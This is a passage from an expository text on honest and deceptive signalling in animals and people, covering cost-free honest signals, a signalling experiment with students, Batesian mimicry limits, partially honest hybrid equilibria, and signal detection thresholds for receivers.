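Only the slope of the cost at the true quality has to match the slope of the benefit. Below that point, the cost can be as small as one likes. Lachmann and colleagues built smooth cost functions with this property that kept honest senders' costs below 0.01 in a version of Grafen's model and below 0.001 in Godfray's. Grafen had found a substantial cost because he assumed that survival takes the form *q* to the power *a*, which makes the cost of a display rise gradually. Lachmann and colleagues call this assumption strong and arbitrary.

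They don't expect all signals to be cost-free, though. The burden of a tail depends on the bird's physiology and probably can't rise abruptly at just the right length, so peacocks may well bear some cost. A steep rise is more plausible when other animals punish exaggeration, as with the sparrows' badges.

The later proof by Számadó and colleagues, which allows honest signals to have any cost at all, shows why the honest sender's cost drops out. Let *z* be the amount of some resource that the sender gets, *B*(*z*) its benefit from that amount, and *ẑ* the amount that the receiver would want to give if it knew the sender's quality, *q*. The sender would usually like more than *ẑ*. Honesty requires something that, added to *B*, moves the sender's best choice to *ẑ*. They call this a trade-off function, *T*, and show that it has the form

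*T* = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

with *ε* greater than zero. The term with *B*′ cancels the slope of the benefit at *ẑ*, so a sender there gains nothing by asking for slightly more or slightly less. The term with *B*″ makes *ẑ* a peak and not a trough. That leaves *D*(*q*), which is what an honest sender pays or receives. It is the same whatever amount the sender asks for, so it has no effect on the choice. It can even rise and fall with quality like a wave, as in one of their illustrations.

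In models like Grafen's, where survival and mating success multiply, the terms are not independent in this way, but honest signals with zero or even negative cost still exist. Earlier modelers had excluded them with two seemingly harmless assumptions: stronger signals always cost more, and the lowest-quality senders send no signal and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions imply that every other sender bears a cost.

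The proof applies only close to the honest equilibrium, so it guarantees only that small lies don't benefit the signaller. Whether large lies do depends on the later terms of the series, which the formula doesn't specify. The proof also doesn't show that an honest equilibrium will evolve wherever one is possible. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge that a population may settle on a partly or wholly dishonest equilibrium instead.

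### Paying people to send an honest signal

The Budapest experiment by Számadó and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. The 196 students played in sessions of 12 to 20. Each session covered three of the nine treatments, with 20 rounds of each. In every round, the computer made half the players receivers and half senders, and assigned each sender a high or low type. The sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and the receiver then gave or refused the prize. Senders earned 1,200 forints for getting the prize, and receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high type or refusing it to a low type.

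The treatments differed in what the signals cost. In one, high types *received* 300 forints for sending the low signal and 100 for sending the high one, while low types paid nothing for the low signal and 1,500 for the high one. If receivers believe the signals, the payoffs are:

| | Sends the low signal and is refused | Sends the high signal and is believed |
|---|---|---|
| High type | 300 | 100 + 1,200 = 1,300 |
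| Low type | 0 | 1,200 − 1,500 = −300 |

The high signal costs a high type 200 more than the low signal and a low type 1,500 more. The prize of 1,200 lies between these amounts, so a high type does better with the high signal and a low type with the low one. The signals should therefore be honest, and receivers can rely on them. Yet the high signal can't be a handicap for high types, who make money from it even before the receiver responds, so under the handicap principle receivers shouldn't be able to rely on it.

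Two other treatments kept these extra costs of 200 and 1,500, but high types sent the high signal for free in one and paid 100 for it in the other. In three more, the two signals cost a sender the same, so there was no extra cost. In the last three, the high signal cost both types 1,500 extra. The table groups the results by extra cost, then by what high types paid for the high signal.

| | Signals that matched the sender's type | Responses that followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
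|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost for either type | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 extra for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 extra for low types, 200 for high types | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High types received 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High types paid nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| High types paid 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The difference in extra costs had a large effect on all three measures, and receivers did better than chance only when that difference was present. The amount high types paid had no significant effect on any of the measures.

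This is good evidence against the idea that cost alone makes a signal honest, though few people may hold such a strong version of that idea. In one treatment that the design classes as a handicap, high types paid 100 whichever symbol they sent, so receivers couldn't learn anything from the payment. Számadó and colleagues note that Grafen would have expected honesty only where both high types paid and the extra costs differed. The fairer comparison is among the three treatments with differing extra costs, and there too the amount that high types paid made no significant difference to their honesty.

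The students also fell far short of the perfect separation that the theory predicts. In the last rounds of the key treatments, more than 90% of low types sent the low signal, but only about 65% of high types sent the high one. Most of the remaining errors were therefore high types failing to signal, not low types lying. Sending the high signal meant giving up a sure 300 for a sure 100, which looks like a mistake until the sender trusts the receiver to respond.

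Receivers trusted the signals too little. A receiver who always followed them in the key treatments would have been right 71% of the time, but actual receivers were right 58% of the time. That is about the rate expected if they followed the signal two-thirds of the time, whether or not it was true (0.71 × 0.66 + 0.29 × 0.34 = 0.57). Cai and Wang's receivers, by contrast, trusted too much. In both experiments, people adjusted their trust in the right direction when the incentives changed, but not far enough.

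One result doesn't fit either account. When the high signal cost both types 1,500 extra, nobody could profit from it, but high types still used it more than low types. Players switched roles from round to round, so they may have been trying to establish a convention that would help them later as receivers. Some people may also prefer to tell the truth.

### Is the handicap principle dead?

Számadó, Zachar and Penn reject the handicap principle, and one of their headings is "The HP is dead". They propose replacing it with "signalling trade-off theory", which explains honest signals by trade-offs that differ with the sender's condition, and dishonest signals by the lack of such differences. They also want to drop the name "costly signalling", because they think its association with the handicap principle has helped that principle survive, and because it leaves out benefits. The models need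 benefits as much as costs, so in their view "beneficial signalling" would be no better or worse a name.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn also argue that the evidence is against handicaps. The peacock's train was the standard example, but it doesn't seem to hinder the bird much. They cite studies in which the train didn't impair movement and males with longer trains took off faster. Their argument about widowbirds is weaker. In a 1982 experiment, Malte Andersson altered the tails of male widowbirds and found that longer tails attracted more mates. They count this as a direct contradiction of the handicap principle, because it shows that the tails are a good investment. But Zahavi also thought that a handicap benefits its owner by winning mates. To contradict him, they would have to show that the tails don't reduce survival, or that the tails' reliability as signals doesn't depend on reducing it.

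Other biologists keep the old name and use it to refer to the cost of cheating. Jay Biernaskie and colleagues wrote in 2014 that costly signaling theory is fundamentally about "the potential cost of faking", and that it covers honest signals that cost almost nothing as well as costly ones. Chisausky and colleagues similarly defend what they call the handicap *hypothesis*, that signals can be honest because they cost some senders more than others, with honest senders bearing a substantial cost. They agree that the handicap *principle*, the claim that all honest signals work this way, is false. They place costly and cost-free signals at two ends of one scale, with the shape of the cost function determining where a signal falls.

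The two sides disagree less than the headings suggest. Both accept that the prospective cost of cheating keeps signals honest, and that honest senders may incur no cost. Carl Bergstrom, one of Chisausky's coauthors, worked out the cost-free equilibria with Számadó in 2001. But the two sides define "handicap" differently. Számadó, Zachar and Penn mean a signal that is honest *because* its honest senders incur a cost, which the inequality rules out. Chisausky and colleagues mean a signal that is honest because costs differ, and whose honest senders also happen to incur one. There may be many signals of this second kind, and only fieldwork can show how many.

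Számadó, Zachar and Penn deny that they are quibbling over words, and they have a point about research practice. Biologists spent years measuring how much energy honest animals put into their displays, which doesn't test what keeps the displays honest. Testing that means finding out what would happen to an animal that exaggerated, for example by artificially enlarging its signal. But Lachmann and colleagues recommended this in 2001 and saw it as a test of costly signaling. Replacing "cost" with "trade-off" doesn't remove the risk of confusion either. In the experiment, an extra cost of 1,500 for both types was also a trade-off, yet receivers couldn't tell the types apart. The word "differential" matters more than the choice between "cost" and "trade-off".

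### What would the signal have cost a liar?

To judge whether a signal is honest, a receiver needs to know how much more it would have cost someone for whom it was false, and whether that extra cost is greater than what such a person would have gained by being believed. The receiver can often see roughly what the signal cost its actual sender, but a high cost to that sender is not enough to show good faith.

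Whether a signal has to be costly to be honest depends on the would-be liar's circumstances as well as on the signal. Számadó, Zachar and Penn point out that an animal close to death has little future to lose, so it may put more into its sexual display than its condition warrants. A display that is reliable in a young male could therefore be misleading in a dying one. Likewise, if traders are honest only because lying would lose them future business, a trader who is about to leave town may lie.

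If a signal costs everyone the same, dishonest people may even be more willing to pay for it than honest ones. Suppose any roofer can rent a smart new van for 100 a day, and customers trust roofers who arrive in one. An honest roofer would make only 80 a day from the extra work, so he keeps his old van. A crook who takes deposits and disappears would make 300, so he rents the new one. Customers are then wrong to trust the new van, even though it is expensive, because only the crook rents it.

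## How much lying can a signal survive?

The smart van was useless as a sign of honesty because only the crook rented one. More often, true and false versions of a signal occur together, and a receiver who can't tell them apart has to treat them alike. Whether the receiver should act on the signal then depends on the proportion that are false. Biologists have studied such mixtures since the 1860s, in harmless animals that look like dangerous ones.

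### Harmless snakes with a dangerous snake's rings

The eastern coral snake is highly venomous and has red, yellow and black rings. The scarlet kingsnake has rings in the same colors but is harmless. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates. The harmful species is the model and the harmless one is the mimic. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) calls the deceived predator the dupe. The dupe loses a meal, and the model is also harmed because its warning becomes less reliable.

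In 2001 the biologist David Pfennig and colleagues published a test using plasticine snakes, some with a kingsnake's rings and others striped or plain brown. Predators tended to avoid the ringed snakes where coral snakes live, but attacked them much more often outside the coral snake's range. The same rings protect a kingsnake only where some ringed snakes are dangerous.

How many kingsnakes can share the warning before predators should ignore it? Assume the mimicry is perfect, so that a predator can't pick out the harmless snakes by looking more closely. Compared with leaving a ringed snake alone, let the predator gain *b* by eating a mimic and lose *c* by attacking a model. If a share *m* of ringed snakes are mimics, an attack brings an average of

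*m* × *b* − (1 − *m*) × *c*.

This is positive, and the predator should attack, when

*m* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

With *c* = 4 and *b* = 1, the limit is 80%. If eight in ten ringed snakes are harmless, a predator that attacks all ten gets eight meals worth 1 each and two bites worth −4 each, so it breaks even. It can tolerate up to *c*/*b* false warnings for every true one, so 100 coral snakes could protect up to 400 kingsnakes. If a bite were 99 times as bad as a meal is good, they could protect up to 9,900.

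So a warning can work even when most of the animals that display it are harmless mimics. If 75% of the snakes with the warning are mimics, any one of them is probably harmless, but a predator should still stay away. The same reasoning applies to the notice at the fork. If ignoring a true notice harms a walker ten times as much as obeying a false one, the walker should obey unless more than ten in eleven notices are false.

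The limit depends on the predator's alternatives as well as on the snakes. In Casey and colleagues' model, a predator scores *r*₁ for eating a toxic animal, *r*₂ for eating a nourishing one and 1 − *η* for avoiding either, where *η* is what it loses by going without the meal. The limit then becomes

(1 − *η* − *r*₁) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁).

Suppose *r*₁ is 0.2 and *r*₂ is 1.2. The limit is 80% for a well-fed predator that loses nothing by waiting and 50% for a hungry one that loses 0.3. If 60% of ringed snakes are harmless, the hungry predator should attack and the well-fed one shouldn't, even if both know the odds.

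### Why mimics do worse as they become common

Casey and colleagues stress that Batesian mimicry is *frequency dependent*, meaning that the advantage of mimicry shrinks as mimics become more common. If every predator had the same limit and knew the exact mixture, mimics would be safe until they made up 80% of ringed snakes and have no protection beyond that. Real predators differ in hunger and experience, so protection declines more gradually. Suppose their limits are spread evenly between 60% and 100%. Then no predators attack at a mimic share of 60%, a quarter attack at 70%, and half attack at 80%. Each extra kingsnake therefore slightly increases the danger to all ringed snakes, including the coral snakes.

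This gives the coral snakes a reason to look different and the kingsnakes a reason to follow them. Casey and colleagues simulated such a chase. In their simulations, a predator avoids any animal that looks enough like a particular pattern, and both the animals' appearance and the avoided pattern can mutate. When all the prey were toxic, prey and predators settled on a shared warning. Biologists call this sharing of an honest warning Müllerian mimicry, as in the black and yellow of bees and wasps. When all the prey were edible, predators kept changing what they avoided and the prey kept chasing the new pattern. Adding edible mimics to a group of toxic species made the shared warning unstable. The simulations held the number of animals of each type fixed, though, so they can't show how common mimics would become.

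A kingsnake probably gives up little to have its rings, but the warning still works, partly because most harmless snakes don't have rings and can't choose to grow them. If every harmless snake in the Carolinas grew rings, the share of mimics might well pass the limit, and the rings would protect none of them. People are closer to that imagined case, because someone who gains from a false message can usually send one. The amount of lying then depends on how many would-be liars find it worthwhile.

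### Partly honest senders and partly trusting receivers

Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, proposed that evolution could produce stable partial honesty even when signals cost too little to keep everyone honest. Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* explains their idea with peacocks. All males in good condition grow long tails, and so do some weak males. A peahen sometimes accepts a long-tailed male and sometimes declines. This is a hybrid equilibrium, like the one between the minors with fake ID cards and the clerk. Unlike the clerk, who could inspect a card, the peahen can only decide whether to respond to the tail.

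Suppose 20 senders in 100 are good and 80 are bad. The receiver gains 1 by responding to a good sender, loses 1 by responding to a bad one, and gets 0 by not responding. All the good senders signal. If no bad senders did, the receiver would respond to every signal, and bad senders would start to signal too. If all 80 did, the receiver would lose 60 overall by responding to everyone and would do better to ignore the signal. The receiver does equally well by responding or not when exactly 20 of the 80 bad senders signal, which makes half the signals false.

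This is the predator's limit again. Let *b* now be the receiver's loss from responding to a liar, *c* the loss from ignoring an honest sender, and *s* the share of good senders. The fraction of bad senders who lie is

(*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (*c* / *b*),

and the share of signals that are false is *c*/(*b* + *c*), or 50% when the stakes are equal. With the predator's stakes of 4 to 1, all 80 bad senders could lie before the receiver had a reason to stop responding.

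The bad senders have to be indifferent as well, or they would all lie or all stay silent. Suppose a liar pays *k* to signal and gains *V* if the receiver responds, which happens with probability *q*. Lying is worth *qV* − *k* on average and staying silent is worth 0, so the liar is indifferent when

*q* = *k* / *V*.

The receiver's response rate therefore equals the liar's cost divided by the benefit of being believed. The table assumes that stakes are equal, being believed is worth 10, and good senders always find signaling worthwhile.

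| Cost to a liar | Bad senders who lie | Signals that are false | Signals the receiver responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 50% | 1% |

Raising the cost of a lie from 0.1 to 8 doesn't reduce lying, because receivers become more trusting, which gives liars just enough reason to continue. Lying stops only when its cost exceeds 10, the full benefit of being believed. Similarly, in Fearon's model of checking, the share of fakes depends on the receivers' stakes and not on the impostors'.

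In this partly honest equilibrium, a signal also stays equally informative as it gets cheaper, always raising the chance that the sender is good from 20% to 50%. But receivers act on it less often. When lying costs a hundredth of what the sender could gain from it, they respond to one signal in a hundred, and when lying is free, they never respond. This fits the earlier result that receivers can't use a free message to tell senders apart when all the senders want the same response.

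The receiver gains nothing either, because responding to all 40 signals brings 20 and loses 20, the same as ignoring them. The liars also break even. Only the good senders can come out ahead, and only if signaling costs them less than it costs a liar or being believed is worth more to them. If a lie costs 5 and an honest signal costs 2, the receiver responds half the time, so a good sender gets 5 on average for a cost of 2. If both costs were 5 and the prize were the same for both, good senders would break even too and have no particular reason to signal. A hybrid equilibrium therefore depends on a differential trade-off, as full honesty does, but one too weak to deter every liar.

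### Why partial honesty may be easier to reach

A population would stay at an equilibrium once it got there, but it may never get there. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) compares how often evolution reaches full and partial honesty. It uses Maynard Smith's model of begging, the Sir Philip Sidney game. A chick is either hungry or full, and only it knows which. It can beg, which lowers its chance of survival, or stay silent. The parent then either gives it some food or keeps the food. Because the two are related, each benefits if the other survives.

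For example, suppose a hungry chick loses 0.8 by going without food and a full chick loses 0.4, while the parent loses 0.25 by giving the food up. With a relatedness of one half, half of the parent's loss counts against the chick's gain. A full chick's net benefit from the food is therefore 0.4 − 0.125 = 0.275, and full chicks stay quiet only if they lose at least that much by begging. If they lose only 0.055, the parent feeds one beggar in five (0.055 / 0.275).

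The parent breaks even on feeding a begging chick when a quarter of the begging chicks are hungry. A meal then prevents an average loss of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, and half of that equals the parent's cost of 0.25. If 10 chicks in 100 are hungry, the parent breaks even when all 10 beg and 30 of the 90 full ones do too.

When a population is not at this equilibrium, false begging and parents' readiness to feed beggars rise and fall in a cycle, much like the innkeeper's false notices and the walkers' trust in them. In the simplest version of the model, this cycle continues forever and the population never reaches the equilibrium.

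Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly, fully honest begging was an equilibrium, and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. In almost half the games, very few starting populations led to honesty. Populations reached partial honesty considerably more often in a similar set of games where begging was cheaper. They then gave chicks a choice between a costly signal that could support full honesty and a cheaper one that could support only partial honesty. In the vast majority of these games, partial honesty was the more likely outcome.

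Wagner (2013), in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found a similar result in a simplified version of Spence's job market, where a diploma costs less productive workers *k* and productive workers *k*/2. Employers either trust diplomas or ignore them and pay everyone the average. When *k* is below 1, some less productive workers get the diploma and a fraction *k* of employers trust it. The rule for *q* gives the same answer, since being believed raises a worker's wage from 1 to 2.

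The payoffs suggest one reason why full honesty is harder to reach. A productive worker gains from buying a diploma only if more than *k*/2 of employers trust it. Full honesty requires *k* to be above 1, so more than half of employers must trust diplomas before productive workers have a reason to buy one. If *k* is 0.2, just over one employer in ten is enough. A cheap signal can therefore catch on while most receivers still ignore it, but once it does, its low cost also attracts liars.

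Wagner tried two rules for how people adjust: imitating those who were doing better, and switching to the best reply to what others were currently doing. When partially honest and fully honest equilibria both existed, more starting points led to partial honesty than to full honesty under either rule. Many populations ended up with no communication.

This result may not hold for every process. Wagner notes that Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth (2001) studied a different one, in which people have limited memories and chance plays a part. In the long run it almost always led to the cheapest fully honest equilibrium, if there was one. Results also differ for very cheap signals. Under best replies, Wagner's populations nearly always reached partial honesty when the diploma was cheap, whereas Kane and Zollman found that partial honesty became hard to reach when the cost was almost zero. This difference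 matters little in practice, because receivers in a partially honest population would hardly ever respond to such a cheap signal.

A bigger limitation is that Kane and Zollman compared partial honesty with only one alternative, in which honest senders bear a substantial cost. They left out the steep cost functions that let honest senders signal at almost no cost, and they acknowledge that their results don't make partial honesty the most plausible explanation overall. Their randomly chosen parameters also don't represent a sample of real birds. The simulations are good evidence that costly honesty is hard to reach, but weaker evidence that partial honesty is common in nature.

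Chance may also keep populations away from the predicted balance. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024) simulated individual animals with the random noise expected in real evolution. Populations evolved toward the hybrid equilibrium but often swung drastically around it. A receiver who measured the amount of lying during a stable period could therefore be badly wrong later, even if the long-run average matched the theory.

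### Looking for partial honesty in people and birds

*Communication Without the Cooperative Principle* (Rubin, Bruner and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory on people. The cooperative principle is the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that a speaker tries to be understood and a listener assumes as much. In the experiment's game, the speaker and listener had diverging interests, and signaling costs were too low to align them. Theory predicts partial communication under these conditions, and the subjects did learn to communicate. The later version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), also concludes that partial communication can occur when interests don't coincide.

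Számadó and colleagues point out that the comparison group played a game in which interests were aligned, so the experiment can't show whether cost itself or a differential trade-off produced the partial honesty. Cai and Wang's senders also passed on some information even when the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages carry no information, so informative messages alone are weak evidence for a hybrid equilibrium. A more demanding test would be to raise the cost of lying and check whether receivers responded more often while the amount of lying stayed the same.

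Kane and Zollman warn that a hybrid equilibrium in wild animals may look like an honest system with some noise unless biologists use the right statistical tests. They suggest looking for variation on both sides, with some full chicks begging and some parents ignoring beggars. But such variation can have other causes. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore a chick's intense begging for up to 20 minutes and then suddenly feed it. The parents might be responding at random, as the model predicts, or waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

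The best field evidence so far comes from the white-necked jacobin, a hummingbird whose males are brightly colored, as are some females. According to the University of Washington, a team that included Jay Falk, Bergstrom and Zollman concluded in a 2025 study that these females mimic males and so face less aggression from other hummingbirds and get more access to nectar. In the team's model, other birds would stop believing the bright colors if every female had them, so the population settles where some females mimic males and other birds sometimes believe them.

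Earlier fieldwork supports the first part of this account. Stuffed females in plain plumage drew more aggression and sexual attention than those in bright plumage. All young jacobins, including those too young to breed, have the bright colors, so competition for mates is unlikely to explain them.

The evidence for the equilibrium itself is less direct. Johndrow (2025), in *Cloaked in Color*, reports that the team based its model on the species' natural history and existing behavioral data, and that documented hybrid equilibria in nature are rare. Other models may fit the same data. If the population is at a hybrid equilibrium, bright and plain females should do about equally well overall. But about 80% of females lose the bright colors as they mature, so bright plumage may instead suit young females and plain plumage most older ones. Each female would then have the plumage that is best for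 her, without any balance between lying and belief. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by making bright females more common in one area. If the hybrid account is right, other hummingbirds there should become more willing to attack bright birds.

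## Where should a receiver draw the line between accepting and rejecting?

A predator that can't tell a kingsnake from a coral snake has to treat all ringed snakes alike. Most copies are less exact. A forged notice may have the wrong letterhead, and a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes still has a fly's body. But genuine signals vary too, and a warden in a hurry may put up a notice that looks less official than a careful forgery. Looking closely helps, but it can't always separate genuine signals from copies, so the receiver has to decide how genuine a signal must look before acting on it.

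### Two errors and one rule

A receiver makes an acceptance error when it accepts a bad sender and a rejection error when it rejects a good one. Either error is easy to avoid alone. A traveler who ignores every notice will never obey a false one, but will sooner or later ignore a true warning that a bridge is out. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on separating messages from noise in communication systems, shows how to balance the two errors.

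Let *p* be the share of senders who are good, *b* what the receiver gains by accepting a good one, and *c* what it loses by accepting a bad one. Rejecting brings 0. The receiver sees only the sender's appearance, *x*. Let *L*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more often good senders look like this than bad ones do. By the odds rule, the odds that this sender is good are

(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *L*(*x*).

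Accepting pays on average if these odds, multiplied by *b*, come to more than *c*. The receiver should therefore accept when

*L*(*x*) > (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pb*).

The left side depends on what the receiver sees, and the right side on how common bad senders are and how much is at stake, both of which the receiver has to know beforehand. If the copies are perfect, *L* is 1 for every appearance, and the rule becomes the predator's limit for attacking ringed snakes.

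### Judging circles by their shade

In *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, Sherratt and O'Neill (2023) turned this problem into a computer game. Each sender is a gray circle with a shade between 0 (black) and 255 (white). Accepting a good circle earns one point, accepting a bad one loses one point, and rejecting either scores zero. Good circles tend to be darker, but the shades of each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25. In the easy version, the average shade is 90 for good circles and 165 for bad ones. In the hard version, the averages are 115 and 140, so the two kinds overlap much more.

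With two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio falls steadily as the circle gets lighter. The receiver therefore needs only one acceptance threshold and should accept every circle darker than that. Writing *μ* for the averages and *σ* for the standard deviation, the best threshold is

*x*\* = (*μ*(good) + *μ*(bad)) / 2 + *σ*² × ln[(1 − *p*)*c* / (*pb*)] / (*μ*(good) − *μ*(bad)).

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, which is 127.5 in both versions. The second term shifts the threshold to allow for the base rate and the stakes. When 70% of circles are good, the logarithm is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, and the shift is 7 shades in the easy version and 21 in the hard one. When 30% are good, the shifts are the same size in the opposite direction. The table also shows how many circles of each kind a receiver using the best threshold would accept.

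| Version | Share of circles that are good | Accept shades below | Good circles accepted | Bad circles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 120 | 89% | 4% |
| Easy | 70% | 135 | 96% | 11% |
| Hard | 30% | 106 | 36% | 9% |
| Hard | 70% | 149 | 91% | 64% |

The base rate matters much more in the hard version, where shade is weaker evidence of whether a circle is good. A shade of 110 is 8.2 times as common among good circles as among bad ones in the easy version, but only 2.0 times as common in the hard version. If 30% of circles are good, the receiver should accept only when this ratio is above 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. It should therefore accept a circle of this shade in the easy version and reject it in the hard one.

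Using shade also helps less in the hard version. A receiver that ignores shade does best by accepting every circle if most are good and rejecting every circle if most are bad. Over 50 circles, using the best shade threshold instead adds about 12 points in the easy version and only about 2 in the hard one.

A larger penalty for accepting bad senders makes the best threshold stricter, just as a lower share of good senders does. Suppose 70% of circles are good in the hard version, but accepting a bad one now loses ten points. The best threshold drops from 149 to 91, and the receiver turns away 83% of the good circles. Two-thirds of the circles it rejects are good, but raising the threshold would still lower its average score. Someone who counted only the wrongly rejected circles would miss this and think the receiver far too suspicious.

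### From mimics to nest-mates

Researchers were applying the theory to mimicry by 1975, when Smyth, Pearce and Oaten published *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve used it to model social recognition. A honeybee guarding a hive, for instance, has to admit nest-mates and keep out robbers from other hives, even though their smells overlap. Reeve's models predict how the guard's threshold should change with the number of strangers and the harm they do.

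Many animals adjust in this way. Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) list several cases in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*. Honeybees admit both nest-mates and strangers more often when nectar is more plentiful and robbery harms the hive less. The brown-and-yellow marshbird, whose nest sometimes contains cowbird eggs, more often rejects eggs that resemble its own when obvious cowbird eggs are also present, which suggest a higher risk. Predators attack rough copies of coral snakes less where coral snakes are common.

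Scharf and colleagues, who include Reeve, went through 361 papers that cited the 1989 models. Only 45 had derived a hypothesis directly from them. The results agreed with the prediction in about 80% of these 45 papers, partly agreed in 11% and disagreed in 9%.

That is a good record, but the tests were less demanding than they sound. Most of these studies tested only which way a threshold moves, and a guess about direction has a fair chance of being right. Over three-quarters used the same model out of Reeve's six, and insects dominate the wider literature. In 43% of the studies, the features the animals were judging changed along with the threshold, which makes it harder to know why behavior changed. Scharf and colleagues acknowledge that their review isn't a formal meta-analysis.

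A receiver that moves its threshold and rejects more good senders should also accept fewer bad ones. But when researchers moved resin between stingless bee hives, an increase in one kind of error did not bring the expected decrease in the other. Paper wasps whose nests had been taken over by a parasitic wasp made more errors of both kinds. A shift in threshold can't explain that. The wasps had become worse at telling nest-mates from intruders, and Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may be manipulating them. If so, a sender can gain by making good and bad signals harder to tell apart, as well as by copying the good ones.

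### Receivers have to learn the threshold

To use the formula, a receiver must know how common good senders are and what good and bad ones look like. Sherratt and O'Neill tested what people do without that knowledge. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly biology students at Carleton University in Ottawa, and showed each of them 50 circles from one of the four versions in the table. The volunteers knew how many points they could win or lose, but nobody told them that shade mattered. They found out whether a circle was good only if they accepted it.

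On average, the volunteers scored less than a receiver who knew the best threshold from the start and more than one who accepted circles on a coin toss. Their choices fitted a sharp threshold less well than a gradual rule called Softmax, in which the chance of accepting rises smoothly with the expected payoff. At the fitted setting, someone who thought a circle was 70% likely to be good would accept it about 81% of the time, and someone who thought it 30% likely would accept it about 19% of the time. Even so, 29% of the choices were departures from the rule in the fitted model.

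When Sherratt and O'Neill looked at the four versions separately, a cruder rule did best in three of them. It sets the threshold halfway between the average shade of the good circles accepted so far and the average shade of the bad ones. People who use this rule learn what forgeries look like but ignore both how common they are and the stakes.

The exception was the hard version with 70% good circles. Sherratt and O'Neill suggest that the halfway rule predicted choices poorly there because it yields a poor payoff, with the best threshold 21 shades from the midpoint. But the best threshold is just as far from the midpoint in the hard version with 30% good circles, where the halfway rule was the best predictor. With only eight or ten volunteers per version, the difference may be due to chance.

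A receiver who rejects a sender never learns whether that sender was good. A receiver who trusts too little can therefore go on turning away good senders indefinitely, while one who trusts too much suffers losses and corrects the mistake.

Suppose a stranger's tips are either always right or always wrong, and a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that they are right. Following a good tip gains 1 and following a bad one loses 1. If the stranger will give only one tip, the listener should ignore it, because following it loses 0.2 on average. If the stranger will give ten, the listener should try the first. Following it still loses 0.2 on average, but there is a 40% chance of discovering that the other nine are worth following, which adds 3.6 on average. A listener who judges each tip only by its immediate payoff will ignore all ten.

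The trap is reversed at the fork in the path, where only walkers who ignore a false notice learn that it was false. Before relying on experience, a receiver should ask which of its choices would have revealed a mistake.

A receiver can escape the trap by accepting some senders partly to learn about them. In one method, Thompson sampling, the receiver picks a value at random from those it still finds plausible and acts as if it were true. An uncertain receiver therefore accepts many doubtful senders at first and becomes more selective as it gathers evidence. In one of Sherratt and O'Neill's simulations, the best threshold was 0.549, on a scale where the senders' appearance had a standard deviation of 1. After 200 encounters, receivers using this method had learned an average threshold of 0.536, though individual receivers still varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

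### When more danger should make a receiver bolder

The rule seems to imply that receivers should be more cautious when danger is more common. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) calls this conventional wisdom "thoroughly misleading" for animals that face the same danger repeatedly.

Consider an animal that hears a rustle and can keep feeding or flee. Here the likelihood ratio is how much more often such a rustle occurs with a predator nearby than without one. The animal should flee when this ratio is greater than

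odds of safety × (what needless flight costs / what warranted flight saves).

If the fraction in brackets stays the same, a fainter rustle should be enough to make the animal flee when predators become more common, because the odds of safety fall. In Trimmer and colleagues' model, the fraction changes. The animal uses one unit of energy per time step and gets two by feeding. It dies if its reserves run out or if it feeds while a predator is present, and it succeeds if its reserves reach a target. As they raised the chance of danger from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the best strategy was to require a *stronger* sign of danger before fleeing.

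The smallest version of this model shows why. Suppose the animal has 2 units and needs 3, and rustles are as informative as in their calculations. If it feeds safely now, it succeeds. If it flees, it has 1 unit left and must feed at the next step whatever it hears, because it would starve if it fled again.

When the chance of danger is 20% per step, an animal with 1 unit left eventually succeeds with probability 0.708. Needless flight therefore lowers its chance of success by 0.292, and warranted flight raises it by 0.708. The odds of safety are 4, so the animal should flee if the likelihood ratio is above 4 × 0.292/0.708, or about 1.65. When the chance of danger is 50%, an animal with 1 unit left succeeds with probability only 0.288. The odds of safety fall to 1, but needless flight now lowers the chance of success by 0.712 and warranted flight raises it by only 0.288, so the likelihood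 ratio has to be above 2.47. The threshold is higher even though danger is more likely, because fleeing leads to another step at which the animal faces a predator half the time.

The reversal depends on two conditions. First, refusing must leave the receiver in a worse position for later encounters. Trimmer and colleagues note that the usual result would return if fleeing didn't reduce the animal's reserves. Second, the danger must last. An animal that expects the predators to leave soon should wait, and greater present danger gives it more reason to wait.

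How cautious an animal should be also depends on the other risks it faces. When Trimmer and colleagues added to their model a constant risk of death from causes the animal couldn't control, the best strategy became more cautious as predators increased, then bolder as they increased further. Field and laboratory evidence for the bolder response is mixed. In one experiment they cite, cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish that had lived with low risk, so a jumpy animal may be one that is used to safety.

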